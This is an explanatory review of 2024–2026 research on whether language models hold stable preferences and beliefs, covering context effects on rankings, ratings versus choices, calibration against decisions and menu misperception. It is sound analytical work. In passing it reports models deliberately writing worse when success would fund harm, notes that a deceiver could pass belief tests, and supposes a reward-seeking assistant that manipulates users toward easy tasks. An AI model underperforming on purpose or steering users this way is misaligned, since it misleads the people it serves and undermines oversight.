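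Models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so the consequences of success can affect the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and did not measure how the models themselves ranked these causes. The worse writing could be a mild form of refusal or the result of a strong preference against harm.

Models' preferences may also affect their advice more than their effort. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study in which Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

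### Does the ranking survive a change of task?

Most tests present a choice without giving any reason for it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) also gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

Models ranked the 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts. The correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

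Exchange rates were even less stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was about 2.5 times the smallest. Some of this gap is probably noise, since five estimates will differ even if nothing has changed.

Noise is less likely to explain another of their results, in which models compared countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

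Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. A journalist, for example, might name one country in an article and another over dinner because she writes the article for her readers. Either way, an exchange rate measured in one context poorly predicts what the model will choose in another.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

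The way an experimenter asks also matters. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations, such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Each configuration rated possible responses separately, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer without seeing any options.

Only 17 configurations gave enough valid answers to compare their ratings with their choices. All 17 chose their higher-rated response more often than chance, with a median rate of about 73%, counting tied ratings as half. However, only ten of the 17 passed all the reliability checks.

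In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it chose between pairs of responses, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the three results would give a tidy profile that matched none of them.

Chetvergov and colleagues also ranked ten values, such as security and benevolence, by how strongly each model's responses expressed them. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, because other AI models identified the values in each text and often disagreed.

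When shown one of their earlier answers beside a prepared response, models strongly favoured their own in all 17 configurations with enough data. In the median configuration, the model chose its own answer in both presentation orders 79 percentage points more often than it chose the prepared response in both. This suggests some continuity between what a model writes and what it picks, but the model may simply favour text that resembles its own, or its answer may be better than the alternative.

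### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

Decision theory explains choices by beliefs as well as preferences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*) tested whether the probabilities a model states could be the beliefs behind its decisions. In one session, a model read about a patient and stated the probability of an illness. In another, it read the same details and decided whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

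If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill includes all the relevant information the model has, its decision whether to diagnose the illness should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the probability looks accurate. The model diagnoses heart disease in 20 of the patients, and 10 of those 20 have it, compared with 20 of the other 80. The rate of disease is 50% among the patients it diagnosed and 25% among the rest, so its decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out.

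Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical case. All 16 combinations failed this test, but most of the failures were small. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict illness reduced the error by about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The other test was whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and the other six were borderline.

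These tests allow almost any utility function that depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. If the function could also depend on the patient's other details, every decision would pass, just as any choices satisfy the independence axiom if we label each prize with the lottery it came from.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some nearly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. They add that passing is closer to failing to refute the claim that the model holds those beliefs than to proving it, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

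*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports the more favourable result that models made approximately rational decisions about which contracts to take on, given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed. Stated probabilities therefore seem to be a useful but incomplete guide to what models do.

### One ranking or a misread menu?

Even perfectly consistent choices may not reveal what a model prefers, because the model may misunderstand the options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal. The assistant may be good at judging which papers are interesting but have too broad an idea of what counts as economics.

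In their model, an assistant picks its favourite from the options it thinks each menu offers. An assistant that recommends films but mistakes *Casablanca* for *Brazil* fits their assumptions.

| Films on the list | Films the assistant considers | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| *Alien*, *Brazil* | *Alien*, *Brazil* | *Alien* |
| *Alien*, *Casablanca* | *Alien*, *Brazil* | *Alien* |
| *Brazil*, *Casablanca* | *Brazil* | *Brazil* |
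| All three | *Alien*, *Brazil* | *Alien* |

These recommendations fit the ranking *Alien*, *Brazil*, *Casablanca*, and a user with that ranking would think the assistant shared her taste. But the assistant never considers *Casablanca*, so it could rank that film anywhere, even first. If developers corrected this mistake, the assistant might start recommending *Casablanca* every time.

Given a list containing only *Casablanca*, the assistant would recommend *Brazil*, which would expose the problem. Kops and Tsakas prove that a stricter test does identify the ranking. To pass it, the assistant must always pick something on the list, and if it ever picks option A when option B is available, it must never pick B when A is available.

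That result assumes that if the assistant considers an option on a short menu, it also considers that option on any longer menu that includes everything on the short one. Without this assumption, we can't infer anything about the assistant's ranking from its choices. An assistant that noticed only the cheapest restaurant on any list would make consistent recommendations, whatever it thought of the food. A language model could easily overlook an option on a long list that it would notice on a short one, so experimenters should check that it has understood the menu before inferring a preference from its choice.

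### What would make it a preference?

Some philosophers think a preference is just a ranking that predicts choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites a criterion from Goldstein and Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming it is rational and has them. Like Davidson's view, this ties having preferences to being largely rational. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, likewise sees no way to attribute beliefs to a model without some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe.

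This criterion concerns a system's actions, and answering "A" or "B" is only one of the things a model does. Correctly predicting 94.4% of a model's choices looks like strong evidence by this criterion, but the ranking did not predict how well the models would write essays. One could limit the claim to forced choices, but one would then learn little from it about what else the model might do.

Consistency alone is also too easy to achieve. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that something in a model must be coherent to count as a belief, but that coherence isn't enough to identify one. For preferences, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that even an "agent" that does nothing can count as maximising some utility function.

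A more demanding view is that a preference must also guide action in different contexts. On this view, the evidence supports some preferences better than others. The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order when the context changed, and harmful consequences affected the quality of their writing. Precise exchange rates between lives have much weaker support because they vary with the context. The models also didn't work harder for rewards they ranked high. People's behaviour often departs from their stated attitudes too, so we can't require a perfect match. But to know whether an AI agent will act on a troubling preference, we need evidence from situations like those it will face.

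Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley and Bales to argue that advanced AI systems need not maximise expected utility. They add that describing a system as a utility maximiser gives little information about what it will do. They suggest building systems that are only "locally coherent", meaning that they rank options consistently within each task but have no preference about which task they are in.

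Trhlik and colleagues' findings partly fit this description, since the models' rankings depended on the task. But a defender of the utility framework could again redescribe the outcomes, treating "saving a life, chosen for a school essay" and "saving a life, chosen for a video script" as different outcomes that one utility function can cover.

This redescription has testable consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose goals change with the user's instructions but whose overall aim is to collect as much reward as possible. If easy tasks earn more than hard ones, it has a reason to persuade the user to ask for easy tasks. A locally coherent assistant has no such reason, because it has no preference about which task it gets. The two could behave identically within every task, so to tell them apart, an experimenter would have to give them a chance to influence which task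 comes next.

### Showing a model its own inconsistency

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise choices that conflicted with a rule they had accepted. An experimenter could do the same with a language model, but its revisions would be harder to interpret. Its training data probably included the claim that rational preferences are transitive and the story of Savage correcting his answers to Allais. If the model changes an answer to fit an axiom, it may be applying a textbook rule or agreeing with a user who seems to think it made a mistake.

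Chetvergov and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they showed models their own earlier answers. The models usually kept them, but nobody had pointed out a conflict. Tak and colleagues found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first. This shows that reasoning can change their answers, but not that they regard the earlier ones as mistakes.

A better test would include Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules. If a model revises its choices as readily to fit one of these absurd rules as to fit transitivity, it is probably just deferring to the experimenter. For independence, the prompt should include both Allais's argument and Savage's, in varying order, to avoid suggesting which answer is right.

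A model's revisions may also not last. Savage remembered changing his mind, but a model that starts a new session without a record of the last one may repeat its original choices. This would show that recognising a conflict when someone pointed it out had not changed how the model chooses, not that its revision was insincere. To produce a lasting change, developers would have to train the model on its revisions or give it a record of them.

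If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, the most informative result might be which choice it changes when shown the inconsistency. Reversing any one of the three would make its choices transitive, so knowing the axiom isn't enough to decide which to reverse. An experimenter could show the model its three choices in many separate sessions, varying the order and wording. If it kept reversing the same one, and the resulting ranking also predicted its advice and its choices in other tasks, that would be better evidence of an underlying preference than its agreement that preferences should be transitive.
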